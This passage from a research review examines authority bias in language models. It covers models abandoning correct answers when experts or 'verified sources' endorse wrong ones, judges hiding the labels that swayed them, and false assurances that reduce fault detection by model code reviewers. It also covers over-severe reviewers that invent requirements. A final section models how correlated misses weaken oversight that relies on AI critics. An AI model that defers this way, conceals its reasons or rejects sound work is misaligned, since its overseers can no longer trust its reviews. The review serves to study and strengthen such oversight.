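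Earlier work had weaker controls. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six models to choose the better of two replies, then added an invented reference to one reply and asked again. ChatGPT kept its original choice in only 66% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 85%. When asked twice with nothing changed, ChatGPT repeated its choice 91% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 86%. The fake reference therefore accounts for about 24 points of ChatGPT's changes and hardly any of GPT-4 Turbo's. These estimates are approximate because the repeat test used a larger set of replies. Many of the questions had no correct answer, so a changed choice was not necessarily a worse one.

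*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) included factual questions with ten options each. When an authority supported a wrong option, the average accuracy of five models fell by 14 points in mathematics, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. On pairs of replies ranked by human preference, the same kind of cue did little harm, and accuracy on one set rose by 8 points.

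With the cue, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell only 3 points in mathematics, from 94% correct, but 17 points in history, from 69%. This suggests that models defer more when they know less, although the measurements are noisy. Without a cue, a smaller version of R1 scored 57% in mathematics in one experiment and 37% in a parallel experiment in the same paper.

### Four levels of expertise

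Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the endorser's rank. They gave multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine to 11 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They asked each question once without an endorsement, four times with a correct endorsement and four times with a wrong one. Each endorsement was a single line without reasons, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B.

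The endorsers in algebra were a high-school student, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a professor. In law they ranged from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel, and in medicine from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when each endorsed a wrong answer.

| Model and subject | Accuracy alone | Lowest rank | Second | Third | Highest rank |
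|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, medicine | 54% | −2 | −3 | −9 | −36 |
| Gemma 3 12B, law | 46% | −15 | −25 | −22 | −40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, algebra | 28% | −21 | −16 | −23 | −23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, medicine | 52% | +18 | +15 | +9 | −6 |

The increase with rank is often uneven, although Mammen and colleagues describe it as steady. In medicine, most of DeepSeek's loss came in the step from chief medical resident, the third rank, to physician. A chief resident is already a doctor and has usually passed the kind of licensing exam that supplied these questions, so the two differ much less in expertise than in their effect on the model. In algebra, DeepSeek followed a high-school student almost as readily as a professor.

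Qwen's results show a problem with the baseline, because a wrong suggestion from a first-year student should not raise accuracy by 18 points. Perhaps the extra line helped the model handle the question format, in which case comparing an endorsed question with one without an endorsement mixes two effects. Comparing endorsers of different ranks avoids this because the wording is otherwise identical. Replacing the first-year student with a physician lowered Qwen's accuracy by 24 points and DeepSeek's by 34.

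Endorsements by physicians also made DeepSeek more confident on medical questions. Its probabilities became more concentrated on one option when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, but more spread out when a first-year student did.

The paper concludes that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but the models could not reason in this experiment. The researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. This probably explains why some reasoning models scored close to chance without an endorsement. Qwen3 4B, for example, scored 26% on a medical test with four options.

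### Questions a model can answer alone

A model can be right to defer to an expert who knows more, just as a person can be right to trust a senior engineer. Deferring does harm only when the model abandons a correct answer.

In a study by Mammen and colleagues, DeepSeek answered 54 of every 100 medical questions correctly on its own and 92 when a physician endorsed the correct answer, so it must have corrected at least 38 of the 46 it had missed, or 83%. When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, the score fell to 19, so DeepSeek must have lost at least 36 of its 54 correct answers, or 66%.

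| Model and highest-ranked endorser | Missed alone, corrected by a right endorsement | Right alone, lost to a wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, physician | at least 72% | at least 36% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, physician | at least 94% | at least 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, physician | at least 83% | at least 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B, senior legal counsel | at least 97% | at least 86% |

These models seem to follow experts more readily when their own answer is wrong, as a sensible reader would. But they also give up many correct answers, and Gemma 3 comes close to copying whatever the lawyer said.

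*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) measured this loss directly in newer models. The researchers asked trivia questions, kept those a model answered correctly without help, and asked them again with a note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The models wrote their own answers instead of picking from multiple-choice options.

| Model | Right alone | Correct answers changed to the endorsed wrong one |
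|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 75% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82% | 83% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 47% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 88% |

OLMo 3.1 was right less than half the time, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses, and abandoning those was reasonable. Guessing cannot explain much of the result for Grok 4.20 or GPT-5.4, which were right on more than nine questions in ten.

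Even so, changing an answer can be rational. Suppose a model is 91% sure of its answer and believes that verified sources are right 99% of the time. When such a source disagrees, the odds favour the source by about ten to one. If the model makes a mistake, it is believing that a source is that reliable because the prompt calls it verified. Kumar and Chopra varied this description in the five open models while keeping the wrong answer the same. Hedged suggestions always changed the fewest answers and verified sources the most, although two intermediate wordings did not always fall in order. A sharper test of bias would sort the questions by the model's initial confidence and check whether it keeps its answer more often when it was more confident.

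*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the four-rank experiment, reports a case that is harder to defend. Gemma 2 9B answered a question about a diabetic patient who had stopped taking insulin. It correctly reasoned that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate and chose the matching option. When a physician endorsed another option, the model gave the same reasoning but chose the physician's option, which said that bicarbonate would be high.

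Joswin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that authority erases the correct answer inside the model. They trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On questions where the physician's endorsement changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers. So the endorsed answer had replaced the correct one just before the model responded, but the diabetes example suggests that the model still had access to the knowledge it needed to derive the correct answer.

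The paper reports that Gemma scored 34% when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, supposedly on questions it had answered correctly alone. But the 34% may also cover questions Gemma couldn't answer alone. The paper puts accuracy without endorsements at about 60%, when it should be 100% on questions Gemma had already answered correctly. The 34% is also close to the 40% that the earlier paper found for the same model across all questions.

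### Attempts to remove the effect

Mammen and colleagues also tried to make models less deferential by changing their activations. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per subject in the style of a professor and again in the style of a high-school student, without saying who was speaking. They averaged the difference between the resulting activations to get a steering vector, a direction inside the model that corresponds to sounding like an expert. Subtracting this vector while models read that physicians had endorsed wrong answers moved accuracy on one of the medical tests back towards its normal level. Adding it made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. Since the vector came from style alone, models seem to represent an expert's way of writing and an expert's title in related ways.

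The researchers do not report how subtracting the vector affected the model's answers when the endorsement was correct. A model that ignored every endorsement would also recover from the wrong ones, but it would lose the benefit of the correct ones, which was 38 points for DeepSeek in medicine.

Joswin and colleagues later recorded how a physician's endorsement changed the activations on each question. Adding that change to the activations for the same question without an endorsement reproduced 63% to 82% of the altered answers. The average change across questions worked no better than a random vector, so they conclude that simple vectors cannot fix the problem. That may be too pessimistic, because each change pushes the model towards a particular option letter. Averaging over questions with different letters would largely cancel the push, even if the models share a general tendency to trust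 experts.

Kumar and Chopra reduced deference by removing an average direction, but the size of the effect varied by model. Qwen3.5 followed a wrong source on 43% of trivia questions before the removal and 5% after. The rate fell from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS and hardly changed in Gemma 4. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source.

### Experts, friends and other models

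In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared human experts, friends and other language models as sources of answers. They gave Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and ethics, with 300 questions of each kind. The prompt attributed the same answer to one, three, five or nine sources, and that answer was correct half the time.

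When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave that answer to 37% of reading questions, 39% of reasoning questions and 64% of ethics questions. When the nine were other language models, the figures were 16%, 16% and 39%. Friends had about the same influence as other models. Larger groups had more influence, but the expert label mattered more than group size.

These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Without any sources, their error rate on the reading questions was 10% to 12%. Nine wrong sources raised it by only about five points when they were models and about 25 when they were experts. That could be too little deference. If each expert were as reliable as the model and judged independently, one dissenting expert would cancel out the model's own view, and two would outweigh it. However, the models had a good reason to trust their own reading,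 because the passage containing the answer was in the prompt.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. The models rarely changed the answers they had given alone. When the human was an expert, they changed 7% of their answers to reading questions, and 91% of those changes were towards the expert. When the human was a friend, they changed 4%, and only 40% of those changes were towards the friend.

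Some models also respond differently when the expert is the user. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The source raised the share of wrong answers by 80 points for Grok 4.20 and 35 for GPT-5.4. The user raised it by 1 point for Grok and lowered it by 3 for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5 responded almost as strongly to the user as to the source. Developers have trained models not to agree with users too readily, and this training may not extend to sources that users quote. But the cues also differ in certainty, since "verified" is a stronger claim than "pretty sure".

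### Status and model size

In a conversation, an authority can argue for a conclusion as well as state it. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had two copies of the same model play people of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher. One copy tried to change the other's mind on a question such as whether nuclear power is safe, and GPT-5 judged whether it succeeded. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded in each role.

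| Model | Lower-status persuader | Higher-status persuader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.4% | 28.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.7% | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.2% | 28.3% | 4.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 22.3% | 25.6% | 3.3 |

Status mattered less in the larger model of each family, although the difference is slight for Mistral. Vijjini and colleagues infer that larger models have a weaker authority bias. But the persuader also knew its own status, so a small model playing a principal may have argued more forcefully. Most topics also had no correct answer, so being persuaded was not necessarily a mistake.

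When the researchers told GPT-5 not to let status influence it, the success rate fell from 16% to 1.6% for lower-status persuaders and from 18% to 1.8% for higher-status ones. The instruction nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but it also made GPT-5 much harder for either to persuade, which would be a drawback if some of the arguments were good.

The kind of status may also matter. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that discussed which of two texts was better. One agent represented the general public and the other had a title. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, agreement with the titled agent's first opinion rose by about 7 points for experts and for respected figures such as mentors, but by 3 for roles with formal power, such as judges. The other agent moved towards the titled agent's view only when that view favoured one text, not when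 it rated the two equally.

Outside these conversations, larger models are not reliably harder to mislead. When Moon and colleagues misdescribed a program's task, accuracy changed by an average of 21 points for GPT-4o and 16 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 70B was also more affected than the 8B version. With the "correct code" comment, however, the smaller Llama was more affected, at 29 points compared with 25 for the larger. Among the newer models that Kumar and Chopra tested, Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, resisted a wrong source about as well as GPT-5.4 and far better than Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-immunity is therefore probably due more to how Google trained it than to its size, though the experiment cannot show which part of the training mattered.

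## Whether models defer more than human reviewers

Studies of human and model reviewers report their results in different units. One reports a 19-point rise in acceptance, another a rating 0.15 standard deviations higher, and a third the share of correct answers a model abandoned. Many of the effects can be compared in size after converting them to standard deviations, although the reviewers were doing different jobs.

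### The results on one scale

The trial with two past presidents as authors shows how the conversion works. Medical Xpress gives acceptance rates of 87% with the names and 68% without them. The odds ratio divides the odds of acceptance in one group by the odds in the other:

OR = (0.87 / 0.13) / (0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 3.1

d = ln(OR) × √3/π ≈ 1.15 × 0.55 ≈ 0.63

The same formula converted the pushback gap at Google. It assumes that opinions follow a logistic curve, which has slightly heavier tails than a normal curve. A normal curve gives 0.66. Butler and colleagues directly measured the effect of Microsoft's senior title as 0.15 standard deviations of the code ratings, so the presidents' names had about four times the effect.

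Two more experiments on models can be converted. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges chose between two replies, one labelled as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin. Swapping the labels changed how often the judges chose the first reply by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points when the label was only "human". The judges rarely mentioned these labels when explaining their choices, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking the lecturer had affected their ratings.

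In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions after seeing answers attributed to peers. When all the peers were wrong, adding an authority label raised the models' average score for endorsing a falsehood from 0.26 to 0.40. The label made almost no difference when all the peers were right, perhaps because the score was already only 0.09.

In the table, a positive verdict figure means that reviewers favoured the higher-status label or moved towards the endorsed answer. A positive detection figure means that they found more errors. (The sections on planted errors in medical journals, the finance paper, Microsoft's job titles, changed author names and expert endorsements explain how the other studies worked.)

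| Study | Reviewers | Comparison | Verdict | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okike and colleagues | 119 journal reviewers | Eminent authors or no names | 0.63 | No difference found, cannot convert |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 journal reviewers | Real authors shown or hidden | −0.38 | 0.0 (±0.3) |
| Huber and colleagues | Finance researchers | Nobel laureate or unknown author | 1.03 | Not counted |
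| Nielsen and colleagues | 4,147 scientists | More or less prestigious university | Under 0.11 | Not counted |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Principal or Level 1 author | 0.15 | Not counted |
| Yabesi and colleagues | 37 students | Senior or ordinary developer | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | More or less prestigious university | 0.04 | Not counted |
| Alharbi | Two open models | Prestigious institutions or no authors | Cannot convert | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) |
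| Zhao and colleagues | Five recent models | High or low reputation | Cannot convert | Not counted |
| Moon and colleagues | GPT-4o | "Correct code" comment or none | 0.27 to 0.39 | Not counted |
| *The Judge Who Never Admits* | Model judges | "Expert" or unknown origin | 0.40 | Not counted |
| *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* | Models | Wrong peers with or without authority | 0.36 | Not counted |
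| Mammen and colleagues | Small open models | Highest or lowest rank endorsing a wrong answer | 0.2 to 1.1 | Not counted |
| Kumar and Chopra | Eight models | Verified source or none | Cannot convert | Not counted |

The 0.40 figure rests on the assumption that the judges chose the first reply 59% of the time with one labelling and 41% with the other. The 0.36 figure comes from treating an average score as a percentage of answers. The range for Mammen and colleagues covers only four pairings of a model and a subject.

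Results in rating points cannot be converted without a standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's ratings rose by 0.5 points, which would be a third of a standard deviation if the standard deviation was 1.5 points, and a whole one if it was 0.5. Alharbi's scores, and those in the experiments with famous economists' names, have the same problem. Kumar and Chopra's results cannot be converted because they kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, so its accuracy without the note was 100% by construction and the odds ratio is infinite. Okike's detection result cannot be converted because the only published detail is that both groups found fewer than one error on average.

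Even the standard deviations behind the converted figures don't all measure the same kind of variation. In Okike's trial, the standard deviation measures how much reviewers disagreed about one manuscript. In Howell's, it mostly measures differences between ten papers, because a model asked again about the same paper tends to give a similar answer. An effect that is small compared with the differences between papers could still be large compared with the variation in a model's answers about a single paper.

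With those reservations, the table shows no sign that models respond more than people to a university's name. The largest effects on people come from famous individuals, while most of the largest effects on models come from endorsements. No human trial in the table tested an endorsement of a wrong answer. The closest human results are Spadini's, where a colleague's comment was correct, and Teplitskiy's, where the other reviewers' scores were fictitious. Neither shows how often a person abandons a correct finding because an expert disagrees.

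### People and models on the same task

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied people and language models as judges of the same kind of material. To test for authority bias, they added fake references to paired answers, as Choi and colleagues describe. Both groups therefore did the same task, which isn't true of any pair of rows in the table. But the study measures which answer a judge prefers, so it cannot show whether either group overlooked more errors. It also needs a control for ordinary inconsistency, like the repeated questions in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. The models of early 2024 are now several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

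Other researchers have compared models with the people in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a standard line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People followed the actors about a third of the time.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, adapted this for seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They told each model that it was in a room with seven other participants, who had all chosen the wrong answer. On questions the models could reliably answer alone, such as which country New York is in, the models followed the group 0% to 7% of the time. On questions nobody could answer, such as the weather on a particular day in 2027, the rate ranged from 0% for Mixtral to 99.9% for GPT-4.

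Liu and colleagues conclude that models conform about as much as people do, using Asch's 36% conformity rate as the benchmark. The seven models averaged 33% on unanswerable questions, but some nearly always followed the group and others almost never did. Asch's lines had an obvious right answer, so the easy questions are the better comparison, and on those the models averaged only 2%. Liu and colleagues also report that most models yielded more to a self-declared expert than to a crowd, and say that people show no such difference. But their "humans" were simulated, so the experiment provides no new evidence about people.

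*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) repeated the comparison with 12 open models and nine tasks, including a text version of the line test. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time on average. Without Llama 3.2 3B, which switched 41% of the time, the average is about 11%. Asking the models to reason first halved the 12-model average to 6.7%. The human figure of 32% again comes from earlier psychology experiments.

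| Who gave the wrong answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| Peers from the same group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Peers from another group | 8% | 7.6% |

These results suggest that a model is less likely than a participant in Asch's experiment to give up an answer because others disagree. They are weaker evidence about reviewing. Asch's participants had to contradict a group in person, whereas a referee writes alone, so 32% may overstate how readily referees would follow someone else. The models' tasks also differed from Asch's, and many were science questions.

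People and models also responded differently to dissent. In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. In 2024, one correct answer among the seven had similarly raised Mixtral's conformity on easy questions from 1% to 36%. The models therefore do not simply count opinions as evidence, because a correct opinion should then have reduced conformity.

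Newer models conform too, but how much depends heavily on how plausible the group's answer is. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model answered each question 100 times, then again with a list of other participants who had all chosen the less favoured of two words. With ten such participants, the share of answers matching the group rose by 49 percentage points if the model sometimes gave that word without the list. If the model had never given the word, the share rose by 30 points when the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and by 0 when the meaning was very different. For words the models sometimes gave, the rise was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

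Following the group was not always a mistake, since more than one word can fill such a gap, and the experiment had no human participants. But the pattern may explain why endorsements can change many answers while author names barely affect detection. If reviewing works the same way, another person's opinion would seldom make a reviewer miss an obvious error but would often decide a doubtful case. The errors that Alharbi's models caught were mostly obvious.

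### The case that models defer more

Kumar and Chopra provide the most striking evidence. In seven of their eight models, a verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers. The human trials of author names show no effect that large. Rank matters as well as the suggestion itself. Mammen and colleagues changed only the endorser's title and found effects of up to about one standard deviation.

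But a "verified source" is stronger evidence than a name on a title page. People asked the same trivia questions with the same note might change their answers just as often, especially if they could not look anything up. The result shows that models defer, but showing that they defer more than people do would require a human comparison group.

More relevant evidence comes from two 2026 experiments on reviewing itself, summarised in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). Liu and Gao found that models auditing code detected less after receiving false assurances from static analysis, an automatic check that examines code without running it. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably restore detection. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that model judges moved their scores towards earlier ones even when told to disregard them. True assurances also reduced detection in the summary paper's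 own tests, where judges caught fewer out-of-date documents when shown a line correctly stating that no replacement was on record.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) cites another experiment, by Melo and colleagues, in which a claim of prior approval made model reviewers more likely to approve vulnerable code. Zhou's system therefore gives the reviewing model no memory of earlier submissions. These results concern missed faults, which the human trials of famous names could barely measure. They are the best reason to worry about model critics, although none of the human trials gave reviewers a false assurance and then counted the errors they found.

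Models may defer because developers train them partly on what people approve of, and people may reward agreement. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) cites studies in which models that were right still gave way to users. Soffer and colleagues suggest that such training may also explain why their models discounted wrong answers from other groups of models but not from people.

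If this account is right, models should defer most to the user, whose approval they were trained to win. Kumar and Chopra found the opposite in Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, perhaps because developers have since trained models to resist users' mistaken claims. The models' remaining deference to sources may come from learning that documents and search results are usually right.

### The case that models defer less

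Alharbi's experiment is the most precise test of whether an author's affiliation affects how well models detect errors. It found no drop in detection, although its models caught few errors under any name. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so models do not follow every authoritative cue.

Model reviewers can also be too severe, which seems hard to reconcile with deference. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks from three sets, each task with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked them to decide whether the code met the written requirement without running it. The table shows GPT-4o's results on one set of 164 tasks, with the sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) they imply.

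| What the prompt requested | Buggy code rejected | Correct code rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.6 | −0.67 |
| Verdict and explanation | 100% | 58.5% | 2.5 | −1.48 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 100% | 73.2% | 2.1 | −1.68 |

The last two values of d' include a small adjustment for the perfect detection rate, so their differences from the first are uncertain. Asking for more made GPT-4o much more likely to reject code but no better at telling good code from bad. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only after a "no", which may have encouraged fault-finding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, with its rejection rate for correct solutions rising from 26% to 36%.

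Jin and Chen also classified the reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48%, the model's stated reason was a flaw in the logic, often without an example that would make the code fail. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that the task did not contain.

Most of these models are old, but in a November 2026 benchmark Zhou found similar severity in some recent ones. Zhou planted 65 defects in software for analysing X-ray observations. Automatic checks stopped 18, and eight models from five providers reviewed the other 47 along with 69 changes that had no planted defect. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects and also rejected the most sound changes.

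Across the eight models, 295 of the 308 rejections of defective changes named the planted defect, so the detection rates do not just reflect a readiness to reject. On average, the models identified about 78% of the defects. The false alarm rate is harder to interpret, because a sound change in this benchmark is one without a planted defect, and it may still have other faults. In all 113 of their wrongful rejections, the GPT models judged the accompanying tests inadequate, and most of these objections pointed to real weaknesses.

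The reviewer in Zhou's system also receives the report of the automatic checks. If the benchmark followed this procedure, the models caught most of the 47 defects despite a report that the code had passed. That is encouraging compared with Liu and Gao's result, but Zhou did not run a comparison without the report, so some models might have caught more if they had not seen it.

Neither study varied the author's name or added an expert's opinion, so neither could measure deference, which is a change in response to such a label. Their findings on severity count against the idea that models approve everything, but a reviewer can reject half of all anonymous code and still approve whatever a senior engineer endorses. GPT-4o rejected many correct solutions in Jin and Chen's experiment, yet in Moon's experiment a "correct code" comment made it more lenient towards both good and bad code.

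The answer probably also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never followed a verified source and Grok 4.20 usually did, so on those questions some models will probably defer less often than humans and others more often.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would give people and models the same works, with the same information about who wrote and checked them. Half of the works would contain planted errors, and the other half would contain none, to measure false alarms. Some reviewers would see no author's name, some an unknown author's and some an eminent author's. Other groups would read that an unnamed colleague, or an eminent one, had already checked the work and found it correct, which would separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of the colleague's rank. Every reviewer would list errors before giving a verdict, and the people who score the lists should not know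 whether a person or a model wrote them.

The models should be able to reason before answering, because reasoning reduced conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiments and partly reversed the physicians' influence in Joswin and colleagues' experiments. Researchers should also avoid comparing raw percentage-point losses if models start with a much higher detection rate than human reviewers. A fall from 80% to 75% and a fall from 30% to 25% are both five points, but the first increases the number of missed errors by a quarter and the second by about 7%. Odds ratios, or d' and c, would depend less on the starting rate.

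Sample size is the main obstacle on the human side. To tell a detection rate of 25% from one of 20%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

independent judgements of whether a reviewer caught a particular error. Okike's whole trial, with 119 reviewers and five errors each, had 595.

If each reviewer judges five errors, 1,100 judgements require about 220 people in each group. The real number would be higher, because whether a reviewer catches one error is not independent of whether they catch another. If the correlation were 0.1, the requirement would rise by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to just over 300 people per group. Doubling the number of planted errors to ten would reduce this only to a little over 200, because each extra error adds less information when the same person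 judges it.

Testing whether models defer more than people takes even more data, because it means comparing two changes. Suppose an eminent name lowers people's detection rate from 25% to 20% and leaves a model's at 25%. With groups of equal size, researchers would need nearly 2,300 judgements in each of the four groups. But model reviews are cheap, so researchers could make the two model groups very large. Almost all the uncertainty would then come from the people, and about 1,100 judgements in each human group would again be enough. The researchers would also need a wide range of errors, because more runs of one model on the same few errors would not show how it handles others.

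Microsoft may already have the human data for such an experiment, because someone could still match the engineers' comments to the eight planted bugs. Models could then review the same code under the same titles, since Butler and colleagues reproduce the code in their supplement. Three of the four snippets come from earlier published studies, so a model may have seen them in training. That would raise its detection rate under both titles but need not distort the difference between them, unless the model caught every bug, which would hide any effect of the title.

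## What deference means for oversight that relies on model critics

A model critic rarely makes the final decision. It reports the errors it finds, and a person or another model decides what to do with the work, based mostly on that report. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes one such system, CrossAudit. One model writes code, and a model from a different company reads it and grades each problem as blocking or advisory. Depending on the project's settings, a blocking problem either stops the change or sends it to a person. Blocked code goes back to the model that wrote it, which gets three rounds of revision by default.

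Deference can weaken this arrangement at both stages. The critic may leave out a fault because of who wrote the work, and the decision-maker may trust the report too readily, as the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews perhaps did. The decision-maker can discount a finding that seems wrong, but would have to repeat the search to find one the critic left out. Alharbi had a model act as editor and gave it two reviews of each paper along with the full manuscript. Its decisions agreed with the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6. The reviewers had given most papers a 7 or more, so that rule accepted almost every paper, and the model apparently did too.

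### One model reading everything

If each work gets a single review, a model critic that detects as much as a human reviewer and defers as much will miss no more errors than the human would. Using one model for every review does extra harm because it repeats the same oversights. A journal uses hundreds of reviewers who admire different people and overlook different things, so a kind of error that one reviewer excuses in eminent authors will eventually reach another who objects to it. If an organisation sends everything to one model, and that model lets an unexplained step pass when the author is famous, it will tend to do so in every famous author's paper, and no disagreement between reviewers will reveal the problem.

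Some evidence suggests that people vary more than models do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models tended to name the same limitations of a research paper, while experts named different, complementary ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and when all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent. But the right answer was whatever most of those same human annotators chose, so the people could hardly all be wrong together, as the models could.

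Running more copies of one model helps less than adding reviewers normally would. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks, one of which was to review short programs, some with planted bugs. For repeated runs of the same model, they estimated a median correlation of 1.00 between the impressions behind the votes, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than one run.

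Dong found more benefit from repetition. On 110 defective programs, one reading by CrossAudit's usual critic flagged 10.7%, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. If the readings had been independent and every defect equally likely to be caught, eight readings would have flagged about 60%. The eight readings also flagged 16% of correct programs.

### The arithmetic of three critics

One safeguard is to use several different critics. Suppose that three read each work and that an error gets attention if any of them reports it. If each catches half of the errors and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.5³ = 12.5% of the errors. If a respected name lowers each critic's detection rate to 40% and their misses are still independent, all three miss 0.6³ = 21.6%. If they also miss the same errors, the three together miss 60%, the same as one critic alone.

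Real critics fall between independent and identical. Li and Hai put the average correlation between models from different families at about 0.6. This table shows the share of errors that all three critics miss. The middle row uses Li and Hai's figure and assumes, as signal detection theory does, that the critics' impressions are normally distributed.

| The critics' misses | No name, each catches 50% | Respected name, each catches 40% |
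|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 28% | 38% |
| Identical | 50% | 60% |

Shared misses matter more here than the name does. Even without a name, going from independent to identical misses quadruples the share that slips through. The share in the middle row may be slightly too low, because *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that average pairwise correlations understate how often all models fail together, at least in large groups.

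Deference could itself create shared misses. Suppose the critics start out independent, but a famous name leads all three to excuse the same fifth of the errors. Each critic's detection rate still falls from 50% to 40%, but the share that slips through is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.30

This is well above the 21.6% that would go undetected if each critic excused different errors. Three human reviewers who all excused the same errors would have the same problem, so the size of the increase in missed errors depends on how similarly the critics defer.

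The rule for combining reports matters too. If an error counts only when two of the three critics report it, independent critics let 50% of errors through without the name and 65% with it. But this rule also reduces false alarms. If each critic independently objects to 20% of sound works, at least one will object to 49% of them, but two or more will object to only 10%.

### Misses that different models share

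Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions and had four reviewers read each function five times. The reviewers were Claude, Gemini, an OpenAI model and an Amazon assistant built on Claude. Each bug broke a specialist convention that the code did not explain. One function broke a medical rule about which codes may be a patient's principal diagnosis, and all 20 reviews missed it. Another swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Only Gemini caught this, and it did so in all five runs. Claude asserted in all five of its runs that the swapped values were the official ones. Adding a different model therefore caught a bug that more runs of Claude would have missed. Because the experiment used only five bugs, chosen to test for shared misses, it shows that such misses happen but not how often.

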